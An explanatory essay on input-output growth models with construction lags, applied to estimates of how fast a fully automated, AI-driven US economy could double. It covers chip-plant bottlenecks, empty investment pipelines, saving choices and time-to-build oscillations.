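A car plant can double its output only if the steelworks, toolmakers and power stations that supply it expand as well, and these take different amounts of time to build. A standard machine tool can be in use within weeks of purchase, while a large chip plant takes years to build. A single average lag can't show whether one slow industry would hold back all the others. That depends on how much the others need from it, which economists record in input-output tables.

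### What industries need from each other

Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s. To build its tables, as Binder explains, statisticians ask businesses what they buy and from whom, then add up the answers by industry. The entries for aluminium smelting, for example, give the electricity, ore and machining that go into a dollar's worth of aluminium. Companion tables list the equipment and buildings that each industry holds. In 1945 Leontief used his tables to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points of the actual figure.

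The first kind of table covers goods that production uses up, and the companion tables cover goods that must be in place before production can start. To see how the need for goods in place limits growth, suppose an economy has only two industries, one that makes equipment and one that puts up buildings. Nobody consumes anything, nothing wears out, and neither industry uses up materials. Each industry needs the following capital for every dollar of yearly output:

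| Capital needed | Equipment maker | Builder |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | $0.75 | $0.50 |
| Buildings | $1.25 | None |

If each industry produces $100 of goods a year, together they need $125 of equipment and $125 of buildings. They add $100 of each per year, so both stocks grow at 100/125, or 0.8 per year.

Other proportions give slower growth. If the builder produces only $50 a year, the economy needs $100 of equipment and still needs $125 of buildings. The stock of equipment could then grow at 1.0 per year, but the stock of buildings only at 0.4. The equipment maker can't expand without buildings, so an economy that keeps these proportions grows at 0.4 and leaves some of its new equipment idle.

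The best proportions here are equal outputs, and the 0.8 they allow is the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest steady growth rate of an economy that reinvests all its net output. It takes its name from the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out how to calculate it. For any number of industries, the condition is

x = Ax + Dx + gBx.

Here x lists the output of every industry. For each dollar of an industry's output, the matrix A gives the materials used up, D gives the replacements for worn-out capital, and B gives the capital the industry must hold. All output therefore goes into materials, replacement or growth. Jorgenson (1960), in *Growth and Fluctuations*, gives the version without a separate replacement term and notes that only one growth rate keeps every industry's output positive. This holds if every industry depends on every other, at least indirectly.

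In the example, if each industry also uses up a fifth of its own output as materials, the growth rate falls from 0.8 to 0.64. Wear of 10% a year reduces it further, to 0.54.

### Adding a lag for each good

Suppose that new buildings take a year to come into use, while equipment can be used immediately. Buildings produced today will serve the economy a year from now, which will be e^g times as large, so the builder has to produce e^g times as much as it would without the lag. In general, a lag of τ multiplies the requirement for a capital good by e^(gτ), and each good has its own τ.

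This puts the growth rate on both sides of the equation, because faster growth raises the multipliers for delay and higher multipliers slow growth. The usual solution is to guess a rate, calculate the multipliers, find the growth rate they allow, and repeat with the new rate. A guess of 0.8 makes each dollar of buildings count as $2.23, which allows growth of only 0.62. That lower rate reduces the multipliers, so the next round gives 0.66. The following rounds give 0.651 and 0.653, and the answer settles at 0.652.

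The one-year lag on buildings therefore raises the doubling time from 10.4 months to 12.8. If equipment also took a year, the doubling time would be 17 months, the same as in the single-good economy with a one-year lag.

The lag also changes the best proportions. Without it the two industries were the same size, but with it the builder's output has to be 1.57 times the equipment maker's. The economy partly makes up for slow construction by starting more buildings.

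### When lags add up

Writing τe for the equipment lag and τb for the building lag, the two-industry economy reduces to one equation:

1 = 0.75·g·e^(gτe) + 0.625·g²·e^(g(τe + τb)).

Each term describes one way the economy reproduces its capital. In the first, equipment makes more equipment, and each round takes one equipment lag. In the second, equipment puts up buildings that house the production of more equipment, so each round takes both lags. The factor 0.625 is the product of the two requirements in that round, 1.25 and 0.50.

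Lags add up in this second loop because the new equipment can't be made until the building is in use, and the next building can't go up until the equipment is in use. Suppose two industries make only each other's capital, and each dollar of capital in either one produces 80 cents' worth of the other's capital a year. The growth rate is 0.49 a year whether one kind of capital takes two years to come into use and the other works at once, or both take one year, because growth depends on the lags only through their total around the loop.

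When builders can order goods separately, the lags overlap, and the total delay is the longest lag rather than the sum. Suppose a new factory needs a shell that takes two years and machines that take one. The owner can order the machines a year after the shell, and the factory opens after two years rather than three. If each accounts for half the cost and the economy grows at 0.5 per year, waiting multiplies the cost by the average of e^0.5 and e^1, which is 2.2. If the machines' suppliers couldn't start until the shell was finished, the money spent on the shell would be tied up for three years, multiplying its cost by e^1.5, or 4.5.

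If two groups of industries need nothing from each other, a lag in one has no effect on the other. Suppose both have a reinvestment rate of 0.8 per year, but one has no lag and the other has a two-year lag. The first grows at 0.8 per year and the second at 0.38. If they start at the same size, the faster group holds more than 98% of the capital after ten years. An industry that buys from the rest but supplies nothing they need doesn't slow them either, as long as they don't have to pay for it. For example, a fifty-year lag in building cathedrals wouldn't delay the construction of factories.

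A simple case is an economy in which every industry needs the same mix of capital goods. Let s be the share of each good in the cost of that mix without lags, and let a be the growth rate without lags. Then

g × (the sum of s·e^(gτ) over all goods) = a.

This formula averages e^(gτ), as the formula for paying for a factory in instalments did. A good with a long lag can therefore matter a lot if growth is fast enough, even if it makes up a small share of the cost.

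### Earlier models with gestation periods

Economists first added lags to models like these to plan and analyse ordinary economies. Truchon (1971), in *On the Importance of Lags in Growth Models*, compared delays in forming capital with delays in meeting the demand for materials and finished goods. Both slow growth, but changing the length of the capital delays generally had little effect, while changing the length of the demand delays could have a much larger one. This is probably because ordinary economies use far more of their output as materials than as new capital, so a delay in materials affects more goods. Capital delays matter much more in an economy that reinvests everything.

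*On the theory of dynamic input-output models with different time profiles* (Johansen, 1978) and *A note on a closed input-output model with finite life-times* (Aberg and Persson, 1981) allow for long construction periods and equipment that eventually wears out. *Dynamic input-output and capital* (Aulin-Ahmavaara, 2000) compares the two models and finds Aberg and Persson's more general, because it allows equipment to lose efficiency in any pattern as it ages.

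Their model uses whole years. For each unit of capacity that an industry will add, it specifies what the industry has to buy each year until the capacity opens. If output grows by a fraction λ each year, every additional year of waiting multiplies the requirement by 1 + λ, which is the yearly version of e^(gτ). Aberg and Persson proved that, under certain conditions, the model still has exactly one steady growth rate and one set of output proportions.

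ten Raa (1986), in *Dynamic Input-Output Analysis with Distributed Activities*, generalised this by replacing each entry in the tables with a distribution over time, which says when an activity uses its inputs as well as how much it uses. The equations keep the same form as Leontief's. ten Raa (2009), in *Applied Dynamic Input–Output with Distributed Activities*, applies the method to the Polish economy and compares the results with those of a conventional model that doesn't spread investment over time.

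Aulin-Ahmavaara points out that the models by Johansen and by Aberg and Persson leave out inventories. In 1981, inventories made up about a fifth of the value of US businesses' produced physical assets. Goods waiting in a warehouse are another form of work in progress, which a model that counts only construction time omits. Aulin-Ahmavaara also describes the same solution method as above, which alternates between calculating the growth rate and updating the requirements that depend on it.

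An economy would not necessarily find its fastest path. Jorgenson reported that every input-output growth model estimated from data by 1960 appeared to be unstable. If the proportions started slightly wrong, they moved further away until some industry's output became negative. The models are unstable because their equations require every machine to be in use all the time. Real firms can leave machines idle and change their investment plans, so the instability is a fault of the equations as a forecast. Still, it means the von Neumann rate is better understood as a ceiling, which an economy reaches only if investors choose roughly the right proportions.

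### Binder's estimate for an automated US economy

The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* applies this method to the US input-output tables for 2017, the most recent detailed set. It uses 398 industries and adds two more, one that makes robots and one that runs data centres. The capital figures start from about $27 trillion of private equipment, buildings and other structures. Binder adds about $7 trillion of roads, water systems and public power utilities, because industry depends on them too.

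In the tables, labour is a good that the economy has to manufacture. A $30,000 robot body working around the clock replaces about four full-time workers. A server with eight AI processors costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, and replaces about 130 workers. The figure of 130 depends on an estimate of how much computation matches a human brain, and that estimate is uncertain by a factor of thousands.

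Binder calculates the growth rate for four levels of plant use. "Full production" means plants run at capacity within their present shifts. "Emergency" means every plant runs day and night, as in a war, but still stops for maintenance and tool changes. The highest level assumes plants never stop. More intensive use reduces the capital needed per dollar of output, but not the materials, since a tonne of steel takes the same amount of ore however many hours the mill runs. Each column of growth rates below adds one more cost to those before it.

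| Plant use | Free labour | Robots and computing | Doubled mining capital | Lags | Doubling time with lags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 18 months |
| Full production | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 15 months |
| Emergency | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 14 months |
| Every hour of the week | 1.38 | 1.26 | 1.20 | 0.95 | 9 months |

Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the last two rows. The lags in the table are one month for equipment and six months for structures. The effective lag is about half the build time, so a six-month lag means a factory takes about a year to build. The economy still doubles in 9 to 14 months, because equipment arrives quickly and builders can start many factories at once.

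These rates apply to an economy with a very different mix of industries from today's. Machinery would rise from 1% of output to 17%, construction from 5% to about 20%, and primary metals from 0.6% to 7%. Binder estimates that reaching this mix would take several years.

The growth rates at emergency plant use, with robots and computing but without the additional mining costs, show the effect of different lags.

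| Equipment lag | No structures lag | 3 months | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| 0.1 years | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| 3 months | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| 6 months | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.46 |

A simple formula reproduces this table. If structures make up 40% of the capital mix and equipment 60%, the equation for a uniform mix becomes

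g × (0.6·e^(gτe) + 0.4·e^(gτs)) = 0.79,

where τs is the lag for structures. Its solutions match all twenty of Binder's growth rates to within about 0.01. The detailed tables are therefore essential for estimating the 0.79, but once that number is known, two lags and two shares are enough to find the effect of delays.

The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* supports this with a model that gives every industry its own lag and includes delays in delivering materials. Each delay is the sum of one part that depends on the good and another that depends on the industry using it. For example, a factory building takes about the same time to construct whatever goes inside, but a chip plant takes much longer to bring into operation than a simple assembly plant. Growth in this detailed model is 0.68, compared with 0.63 in a version with only two lags.

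### Are the lags short enough, and the other costs high enough?

Binder argues for short lags. He says equipment mainly needs time for transport, installation and testing, which takes weeks to months. Some specialised machines take over a year to arrive, but much of that can be time in a queue. For structures, he cites Tesla's factory in Shanghai, which took 168 days to build, and argues that robot crews working day and night could build factories in three to six months. That would imply an effective lag of two or three months.

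The conclusion also holds under less optimistic assumptions. If large factories still took two years to build, and the effective lags were one year for structures and three months for equipment, the growth rate in the table would be 0.57 and the economy would double in less than 15 months. Even if the effective lag for structures were two years, meaning factories took about four years to build, the economy would double in about a year and a half.

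Other assumptions matter at least as much as the lags. In Binder's more technical estimates, a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and computing cuts the growth rate at emergency plant use from 0.79 to 0.46, before any lags. That is about as large a reduction as a two-year lag for structures and a six-month lag for equipment together. Yet he claims in his essay that even a tenfold increase wouldn't significantly affect growth.

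Binder also seems to allow too little for a full switch away from fossil fuels. He doubles mining capital to cover both this switch and poorer ores, which lowers growth from 0.79 to 0.70. Metal scarcity alone would have little effect, because the economy mostly needs iron, which is abundant. Oil is much scarcer, with only enough to build about one more capital stock the size of today's. Binder's growth rate would be 0.45 if the economy ran entirely on solar panels with four hours of battery storage, at the prices projected for 2030, and 0.50 if it ran on nuclear power. Both are far below 0.70. Applying the simple formula to the solar case, with the same one-month and six-month lags, gives 0.41, or a doubling about every 20 months.

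How fast machines wear out matters less. Binder assumes they last the same number of years however hard they work. If wear rose in proportion to output, the growth rate would fall by about 0.025 at emergency use and 0.09 at continuous use.

The results also seem to hold outside the United States. Assuming free labour and current plant use, and using less detailed data, Binder finds an average growth rate of 0.54 across the industrial countries with usable figures, ranging from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France. The US rate by this method is also 0.54, slightly below the 0.61 from the detailed tables, probably because broad categories hide differences within industries.

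Binder says the calculation gives a maximum for given production methods. It assumes that machines can do all the necessary work, that the economy reinvests everything and that technology stays as it was in 2017. If people instead consume a share of output that is optimal in a standard economic model, the 0.59 falls to 0.32 and the 0.95 to 0.57. But those production methods suit human workers at human wages, and an economy of robots could probably find better ones.

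Full automation may not be necessary for the first few doublings. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before running short of labour. This assumes that the freed workers could learn the remaining tasks, and that those tasks wouldn't need more people per unit of output as production became more complex.

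*How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* is Moorhouse's (2026) podcast interview with Binder. Someone who shared it on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". The objection is fair, since the calculation assumes full automation and doesn't estimate how likely it is. But the calculation does show that ordinary construction lags are a weak reason to expect slow growth if full automation happens.

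### Would chip plants hold everything back?

Averages can hide an industry that is both slow and indispensable. Chip plants are the obvious candidate, because every robot and data centre needs chips. When a reader raised this, Binder replied that a larger sector can make up for longer lead times. Posting as djbinder, he also argued that chip production is too small a share of the necessary capital to be the bottleneck, but added that he hadn't investigated chips in detail and that the data might hide a bottleneck inside a broader industry.

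The formula for a uniform capital mix can test this reply. Suppose the economy would grow at 0.8 per year without lags. Chip plants make up 2% of the capital it needs and take three years to start producing after the economy pays for them, while everything else works at once. Then

g × (0.98 + 0.02·e^(3g)) = 0.8,

and the growth rate is 0.70. The doubling time rises from 10.4 months to 11.9, even though a chip plant takes three years. The next table gives the results for larger shares, and for an economy that would grow at 2 per year without lags.

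| Share of capital with a three-year lag | g, if 0.8 without lags | Doubling time | Share of investment in the slow industry | g, if 2 without lags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 10.4 months | None | 2.0 |
| 2% | 0.70 | 11.9 months | 14% | 1.19 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 13.3 months | 26% | 1.01 |
| 10% | 0.56 | 14.9 months | 37% | 0.88 |
| 20% | 0.48 | 17.2 months | 52% | 0.75 |
| All | 0.31 | 26.6 months | 100% | 0.48 |

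(The doubling times and investment shares are for the economy that would grow at 0.8.)

Binder's reply is therefore correct for a small industry, but the larger sector slows growth in the rest of the economy. At a growth rate of 0.70, the economy becomes about eight times as large while one chip plant is being built, so it needs about seven plants under construction for every one in operation. Chip plants then take 14% of all investment instead of 2%, which leaves less for everything else.

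If 20% of capital had a three-year lag, making the slow industry larger would no longer help much. More than half of all investment would go into that industry, and growth would fall by 40%.

The slowest essential good affects the doubling time more as capital becomes more productive. At 2 per year, the top of the range that Binder considers likely after production methods adapt to robots, the same small industry with a 2% share and a three-year lag cuts growth to 1.19. That is a loss of two-fifths, compared with about an eighth in the slower economy.

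Two per cent is probably the right order of magnitude for chip plants if Binder's computing costs are correct. In his fastest-growing economy, data centres account for only 0.5% of output and the whole electronics industry for 6.4%. If all of electronics had a three-year lag, and its share of capital were the same as its share of output, growth would fall from 0.80 to 0.60. But Binder also says that computing could slow growth substantially if replacing people took a thousand times as much of it as he assumes. The chip industry would then no longer be small, and its lag would slow growth more.

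The three-year lag for chip plants might also be too short, because the plants need specialised machines, whose makers may have to build new factories before they can supply more. If that added a year to the lag for the entire 2% of capital, growth would be 0.64 instead of 0.70. The actual effect should be smaller, since the machine makers' factories are only part of the cost of a chip plant and only that part has to wait through both lags. Slow factories for robot gearboxes wouldn't add to this delay, because the economy can build them at the same time as the chip plants.

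*Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* addresses the narrower question of whether AI that could do all digital office work at ten times human speed would greatly speed up the growth of advanced chip production over the following decade. It concludes that it probably would not. This is compatible with Binder's reply, because the larger sector makes up for the lag only if the economy started the additional plants three years earlier, and an economy that has just automated its work won't have started them.

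## The first doublings: empty pipelines, outside funding and saving

The growth rates so far apply to an economy that has been growing steadily for years and has projects at every stage of completion. An economy that has only just become able to build machines without workers has no such pipeline. Much of its capital is also the wrong kind, such as shops and houses, and its people still have to decide how much of the new output to reinvest. For these reasons, its first doubling can take two or three times as long as later ones.

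### Starting with nothing under construction

Suppose the economy that reinvests at 0.8 per year with a one-year lag starts with one unit of working capital and nothing on order. We can then solve K'(t) = 0.8·K(t − 1) one year at a time, because the capital that arrives in any year depends only on the capital that was working the year before.

During the first year nothing arrives, so K stays at 1. During the second year, the orders from the first year arrive at a constant rate of 0.8, so K = 1 + 0.8(t − 1), which reaches 1.8. During the third year, arrivals are 0.8 times that rising line, so

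K = 1.8 + 0.8(t − 2) + 0.32(t − 2)²,

which reaches 2.92. Mathematicians call this the method of steps. The general solution is

K(t) = 1 + a(t − τ) + a²(t − 2τ)²/2 + a³(t − 3τ)³/6 + …,

where each term counts only from the moment its bracket becomes positive. The terms are generations. The 1 is the original capital, the next term is the capital it paid for, the third is the capital which that capital paid for, and so on. After six years the economy has 12.7 units, of which 4 belong to the first new generation, 5.1 to the second and 2.3 to the third.

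| Year | Capital, empty pipeline | Capital, full pipeline | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.63 | 61% |
| 2 | 1.80 | 2.66 | 68% |
| 3 | 2.92 | 4.35 | 67% |
| 4 | 4.77 | 7.10 | 67% |
| 5 | 7.78 | 11.59 | 67% |

The first doubling takes 2.2 years, compared with 1.4 on the steady path. Every later doubling takes 1.4 years, so the economy stays about ten months behind, at 67% of the size it would have had with a full pipeline.

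In general the ratio is 1/(1 + gτ), and the time lost is ln(1 + gτ)/g. Since ln(1 + gτ) is always less than gτ, starting with an empty pipeline causes a one-time delay of less than one lag.

The ratio also shows what unfinished capital is worth. On the steady path, this economy has 63 machines on order for every 100 in operation. Discounting each machine on order at the growth rate g for the time until it starts work makes the 63 equivalent to 49 working machines. The economy with a full pipeline therefore starts with the equivalent of 149 machines, and 100/149 is 67%. Fabbri and colleagues use the same weighting in their model. They add the discounted value of the output that capital in the pipeline will produce to current output, and call the total "equivalent capital".

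A pipeline left over from slow growth doesn't help much. If the economy had been ordering only ten machines a year for every 100 it owned, the ten on order at the start would count as about eight, and the economy would be eight months behind instead of ten months.

The first doubling is especially slow compared with later ones when lags are long or capital is very productive. If capital can pay for itself within one lag, the first doubling takes τ + 1/a years. With two-year lags and a = 0.8, that is 3.25 years, compared with 1.8 years on the steady path. The factories described earlier, which take a year to build and each earn the price of another every month, would need 13 months for their first doubling and about 4.5 months for later ones. Their number would not grow at all in the first year. Flat output soon after automation is therefore weak evidence about how fast the economy will eventually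 grow.

### Money from the existing economy

A new automated sector doesn't have to finance itself from the first day. Suppose it starts with no machines at all, and outside investors pay for F machines a year. After the first lag, its capital follows

K'(t) = aK(t − τ) + F.

If L = K + F/a, then L'(t) = aL(t − τ), which is the equation without funding, and L starts at F/a with an empty pipeline. A permanent grant of F machines a year therefore has the same long-run effect as a gift of F/a working machines on the first day. With a = 0.8, a grant of ten machines a year has the same long-run effect as 12.5 machines at the start.

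Outside funding raises the amount of capital at each date but doesn't change the final growth rate, g. Doubling the grant doubles capital at every date, so every milestone after the start arrives about one doubling time sooner. Most of the benefit comes from the early payments, because they have the longest time to compound. In the example, the first five years of a permanent grant account for 91% of its long-run effect.

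Outside funding makes early growth faster than the steady rate. If investors fund ten machines a year, the sector has 10 machines after two years, then 24, 47, 85 and 146 at yearly intervals. The annual increases are 140%, 96%, 80% and 73%, approaching the steady rate of 63%. An empty pipeline has the opposite effect on early growth, so neither the first flat year nor the boom that follows is a good guide to the steady rate.

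Binder uses a similar calculation, without lags, to estimate how long an automated sector would take to match the rest of the economy. If investors put a share f of GDP into the sector each year, and capital is worth κ years of output, total output doubles after

(1/g)·ln(1 + gκ/f) years.

Binder estimates about five years if the share is 13%, which is roughly what the United States now spends on physical capital, and about twelve if it is 0.1%. Cutting the funding by a factor of 130 adds just seven years because the sector soon pays for most of its own growth.

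A lag matters more here than for a single doubling on the steady path, because the sector has to double many times before it is as large as the economy around it, and the lag lengthens each doubling. With a maximum growth rate of 0.6 and capital worth three years of output, 13% funding doubles total output in 4.5 years if new capital works at once, and in 7.6 years with a one-year lag.

### An economy with the wrong mix of industries

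The same problem arises inside an economy that tries to convert itself. Suppose it has 100 machines, of which only ten can make machines, while the other 90 make consumer goods and can't switch. If the ten and the machines they build reinvest at 0.8 per year, their number has to grow elevenfold, from 10 to 110, before the economy's total doubles to 200.

| | First doubling | Second | Third | Steady path |
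|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lag | 3.0 years | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| One-year lag | 5.7 years | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.4 |

The lag adds 2.7 years to the first doubling, compared with six months to a doubling on the steady path. The machine-making sector doubles about three and a half times during that first doubling, and it also starts with an empty pipeline.

Binder models this conversion for the actual US economy, in a follow-up to the estimates of its maximum growth rate. The model has 71 industries rather than the 400 in the earlier calculation, because the optimal path takes too long to compute with the more detailed tables. An imaginary planner decides at every moment how much of each industry's capacity to use and where to invest. The planner must keep consumption of every good, as well as exports and imports, at today's levels. Robots and AI replace all workers on the first day, but every industry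 otherwise keeps its present methods.

The planner's ultimate choice of goods makes little difference. According to the turnpike theorem, the best plan over a long enough period is to move quickly to the mix of industries that grows fastest, stay close to it, and turn to the desired goods only near the end, much as a driver on a long journey goes out of the way to join a motorway.

Industries double at very different speeds. Machinery and metals take only months, because the country makes so little of them compared with what rapid growth requires. Energy is the slowest of the important industries because it is already large, which leaves little slack to redirect, and because power stations need a lot of capital. Binder uses energy as the best single measure of the size of the economy, since everything else requires it. The next table shows how many years each doubling of energy output takes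 without construction lags.

| Labour and plant use | First doubling | Second | Third | Steady path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, current use | 4.1 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Robots and computing, current use | 4.3 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Robots and computing, emergency use | 2.4 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

The pattern is close to that of the economy with ten machine-making machines, which suggests that the shortage of capital-goods industries explains most of the slow start. Using plants day and night speeds up the first doubling far more than free labour would.

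Tearing down existing capital to reuse its parts would save a few months at most, even if builders could recover an unrealistically large share of its value. The country has about $50 trillion of fixed assets, but people still need most of them, and much of the rest is housing, which is little use for building factories.

Binder then adds a lag between paying for capital and using it. This economy starts with no projects under way and the wrong mix of industries. The lags for structures and equipment are the same as in the earlier estimates, averaging 0.3 to 0.5 years. With these lags, the first doubling takes about four years instead of 2.4.

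The planner also saves an extreme share of output, more than 60% by the second year and almost 90% by the fourth, because consumption stays fixed while output grows. Binder therefore also solves the model with an upper limit on saving, still without letting consumption fall below today's level. The next table gives the first doubling time of energy output and then the second, in years, with emergency plant use.

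| Limit on saving | No lag | Half-year lag | One-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 70% of output | 2.4, then 1.4 | 4.1, then 1.9 | 5.6, then 2.2 |
| 50% | 2.6, then 1.9 | 4.3, then 2.3 | 5.8, then 2.6 |
| 30% | 3.8, then 2.8 | 5.3, then 3.2 | 6.7, then more than 3.3 |

A one-year lag adds about three years to the first doubling, whatever the limit on saving. Raising that limit from 50% to over 70% shortens this doubling by only about two months, because the economy can't yet make enough machinery and structures to absorb the extra money. A higher limit matters more for the second doubling, once those industries have grown.

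With 50% saving and a half-year lag, the second doubling takes 2.3 years. That pace is still some way below the maximum growth rate, which Binder describes it as approaching. With a uniform half-year lag, an economy with the model's maximum rate of 0.71 would double about every 1.3 years if it reinvested everything. Much of the gap comes from consumption, so it wouldn't close while people consumed half of output.

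These times are the best a planner with perfect foresight could achieve. Real investors might take a while to redirect their money, and Binder notes that builders would still be learning automated construction, so early lags could be longer. But the economy would probably have shifted substantially towards machinery and data centres before full automation, which would shorten the conversion. Binder doesn't estimate which effect is larger. The first doubling could take four or five years even if later doublings take only about a year each, so a forecast that gives only one of these figures can mislead.

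### Echoes

The growth rate of the economy with an empty pipeline fluctuates before it settles. With a = 0.8 and a one-year lag, the rate is zero for a year, jumps to 0.80 when the first orders arrive, falls to 0.44 by the end of the second year and then rises to about 0.49. It jumps to 0.80 because the economy hasn't grown since it placed those first orders. It then falls because the economy grows during the second year, while the capital arriving that year was ordered when the economy was smaller.

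Economists call such repetitions echoes. They are much more noticeable when capital is very productive. For the factories that earn the price of another every month, successive doublings take the following times:

| Doubling | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | 8th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 13 | 2 | 4 | 6.6 | 3.6 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 4.6 |

The steady doubling time is 4.5 months. Extrapolating from the second doubling would give more than twice the growth rate this economy can sustain, and extrapolating from the fourth would give a rate a third too low.

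The echoes come from the complex solutions, s = x + iy, of the characteristic equation, s = a·e^(−sτ). The wave that each one adds to the path of capital repeats every 2π/y years. Separating the real and imaginary parts gives

x = a·e^(−xτ)·cos(yτ) and y = −a·e^(−xτ)·sin(yτ).

For a positive y, the sine has to be negative, so yτ must be greater than π and every wave repeats in less than two lags. By contrast, cycles in Kalecki's business cycle model can be many times longer than the lag, because more capital discourages new orders. In 1935, the economists Ragnar Frisch and Harald Holme found that the solutions of Kalecki's equation include an infinite series of shorter waves besides the main one.

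With long lags, the waves fade slowly relative to the trend. The next table describes the most persistent wave in an economy with a = 0.8.

| Lag | Time between peaks | Time to shrink by 90% relative to the trend |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 9 months | 5 months |
| 1 year | 1.5 years | 1 year |
| 2 years | 2.8 years | 2.5 years |
| 5 years | 6.7 years | 8.5 years |
| 10 years | 13 years | 21 years |

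When aτ is above 3π/2, or about 4.7, the wave grows in absolute terms, as it does in the example with the very productive factories. The trend grows faster, so the wave shrinks relative to it, by about 60% a year in that example.

Models that count time in whole periods can miss the echoes entirely. *Unifying time-to-build theory* (Bambi and Gori, 2012) compares a model in which people make decisions at fixed intervals with one in which they make them continuously. Capital takes equally long to build in both. If the interval is as long as the construction lag, output returns smoothly to its steady level. If decisions are more frequent, output oscillates, and the deviations in output are up to 6% larger with continuous decisions than with quarterly ones. A yearly spreadsheet with a one-year lag would miss the echoes for the same reason.

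### When people choose how much to save

A fixed reinvestment rate means that people save the same share of output whatever happens. If they can look ahead, they will save more at some times than at others. Bambi built this choice into an AK model with a fixed lag. Leaving out depreciation, the equation is

k'(t) = Ak(t − τ) − c(t),

where c is consumption, k includes capital still under construction, and Ak(t − τ) is output. Households choose the path of consumption that maximises

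∫ e^(−ρt)·c(t)^(1−σ)/(1 − σ) dt.

The constant ρ measures impatience, and σ measures how strongly households prefer steady consumption to consumption that rises or falls.

The solution depends on the growth rate the economy would have if it saved everything. Call this ξ, so that ξ = A·e^(−ξτ). It is also the interest rate, since it is the return on giving up some consumption today and reinvesting the proceeds again and again. In the form that Fabbri and colleagues give, households consume a fixed fraction of equivalent capital, the measure that adds the discounted pipeline to current output. Equivalent capital then grows at a constant rate,

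g = (ξ − ρ)/σ,

and so does consumption. This is the single steady path that Bambi's economy approaches through oscillations.

Suppose A is 0.8, the lag is one year, ρ is 0.03 and σ is 2. The interest rate ξ is then 0.49, so g is 0.23 and the economy doubles every 3.0 years. Without the lag, the interest rate would be 0.8 and the doubling time 1.8 years. The lag slows growth both by delaying new capital and by lowering the interest rate, which leads households to save 36% of output instead of 48%. If they still saved 48% despite the lag, the doubling time would be 2.4 years.

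Starting from an empty pipeline, these households save 47% of output at first. They know that output will rise in a year, so they let consumption grow at 23% a year from the beginning. Output is flat during the first year, so their saving share has to fall to 33%. It rises to 36% when new capital begins to arrive. Consumption grows smoothly throughout, and only investment is irregular. Capital takes 3.8 years to double the first time.

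The rule fails if far more capital is under construction than in operation, because households would then want to consume more than the economy currently produces, and they can't consume unfinished factories. Fabbri and colleagues note that proving a given economy never runs into this constraint can be very hard.

*Optimal policy and consumption smoothing effects* (Bambi, Fabbri and Gozzi, 2012) examines how the lag affects the interest rate and, through it, how much households smooth their consumption. It also examines how quickly the economy approaches steady growth. An earlier version, *Optimal policy and consumption smoothing effects in the time-to-build AK model* (Bambi, Fabbri and Gozzi, 2009), calls ξ the "maximum capital reproduction rate" instead of the interest rate.

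In the original paper, Bambi simulates several lag lengths and argues that the model helps explain why economies with more volatile growth tend to grow more slowly on average. Long lags could cause both, because they reduce the steady growth rate and make the oscillations last longer.

The timing of payments has similar effects. *Generically Distributed Investments on Flexible Projects and Endogenous Growth* (Bambi, Di Girolami and colleagues, 2016) compares economies that differ only in when they spend money on their projects. If projects take two years, an economy that spends most of the money near the end is 37% richer after a century than one that spends it all at the start, and 9% richer than one that spreads it evenly. If projects take five years, late spending makes the economy 110% richer than spending everything at the start. The 37% and 110% gaps amount to only 0.3 and 0.7 percentage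 points of growth a year. The spending patterns that slow growth most also make the economy converge most slowly. Depending on the pattern, the speed of convergence differs by 24% to 106% with two-year projects, and by 56% to 252% with five-year ones.

### Can the oscillations last?

Smoothing also weakens the cycles in economies with diminishing returns to capital. In *Time-to-Build Echoes*, Collard, Licandro and Puch (2006) simulate one that suddenly loses 5% of its capital. Without a lag, it recovers smoothly. With a two-period lag, the path is almost the same, except for a short wait before output starts to recover. With a 20-period lag, output stays low until the first replacements arrive, so households have to spread their extra investment over a long time. Further investment becomes less attractive as the replacements near completion, and by the time they arrive it has fallen to 6%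 below normal. That shortfall causes another shortage of new capital 20 periods later, and the cycle repeats with ever smaller swings.

The swings shrink because households look ahead. Someone who saves today trades consumption now for consumption after the lag, so the decision depends on how scarce goods will be then. If a lot of new capital is already under construction, goods will be plentiful when today's investment matures, and households have less reason to invest more. In Kalecki's model, firms respond only to present conditions and so tend to order too much.

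If lags are long enough, even foresight doesn't remove the cycles. Bambi and Gori derive how long the lag must be for cycles to become permanent in an economy with diminishing returns. With the values they use for quarterly data, their formula gives about 34 quarters, or eight and a half years, which is much longer than most factories take to build. *Hopf Cycles in One-Sector Optimal Growth Models with Time Delay* (Özbay, Sağlam and Yüksel, 2017) gives more general conditions for such an economy to settle into a repeating cycle.

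Delays in putting inventions to use may be long enough to cause lasting booms and slumps. Bambi, Gozzi and Licandro (2014), in *Endogenous growth and wave-like business fluctuations*, add these delays to a model in which research creates new kinds of products, and find that consumption, research and output can then fluctuate permanently around a growing trend. They argue that the long delays observed make this a plausible explanation of medium-term economic swings. An automated economy that kept inventing new products might therefore have such cycles even if its factories took only months to build.

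## Improving technology and shorter lags

Nearly all the model economies so far have had fixed technology and the same construction lag for every new machine. Binder expects the first assumption to fail within a few doublings, because AI minds would by then vastly outnumber human ones and would transform production. A growing economy might also learn to build faster. In models without lags, improving technology can accelerate growth so sharply that output becomes infinite in finite time, which is called a finite-time singularity. A fixed lag usually prevents this, but it can still happen if the lag keeps shrinking.

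### Productivity that grows with the economy

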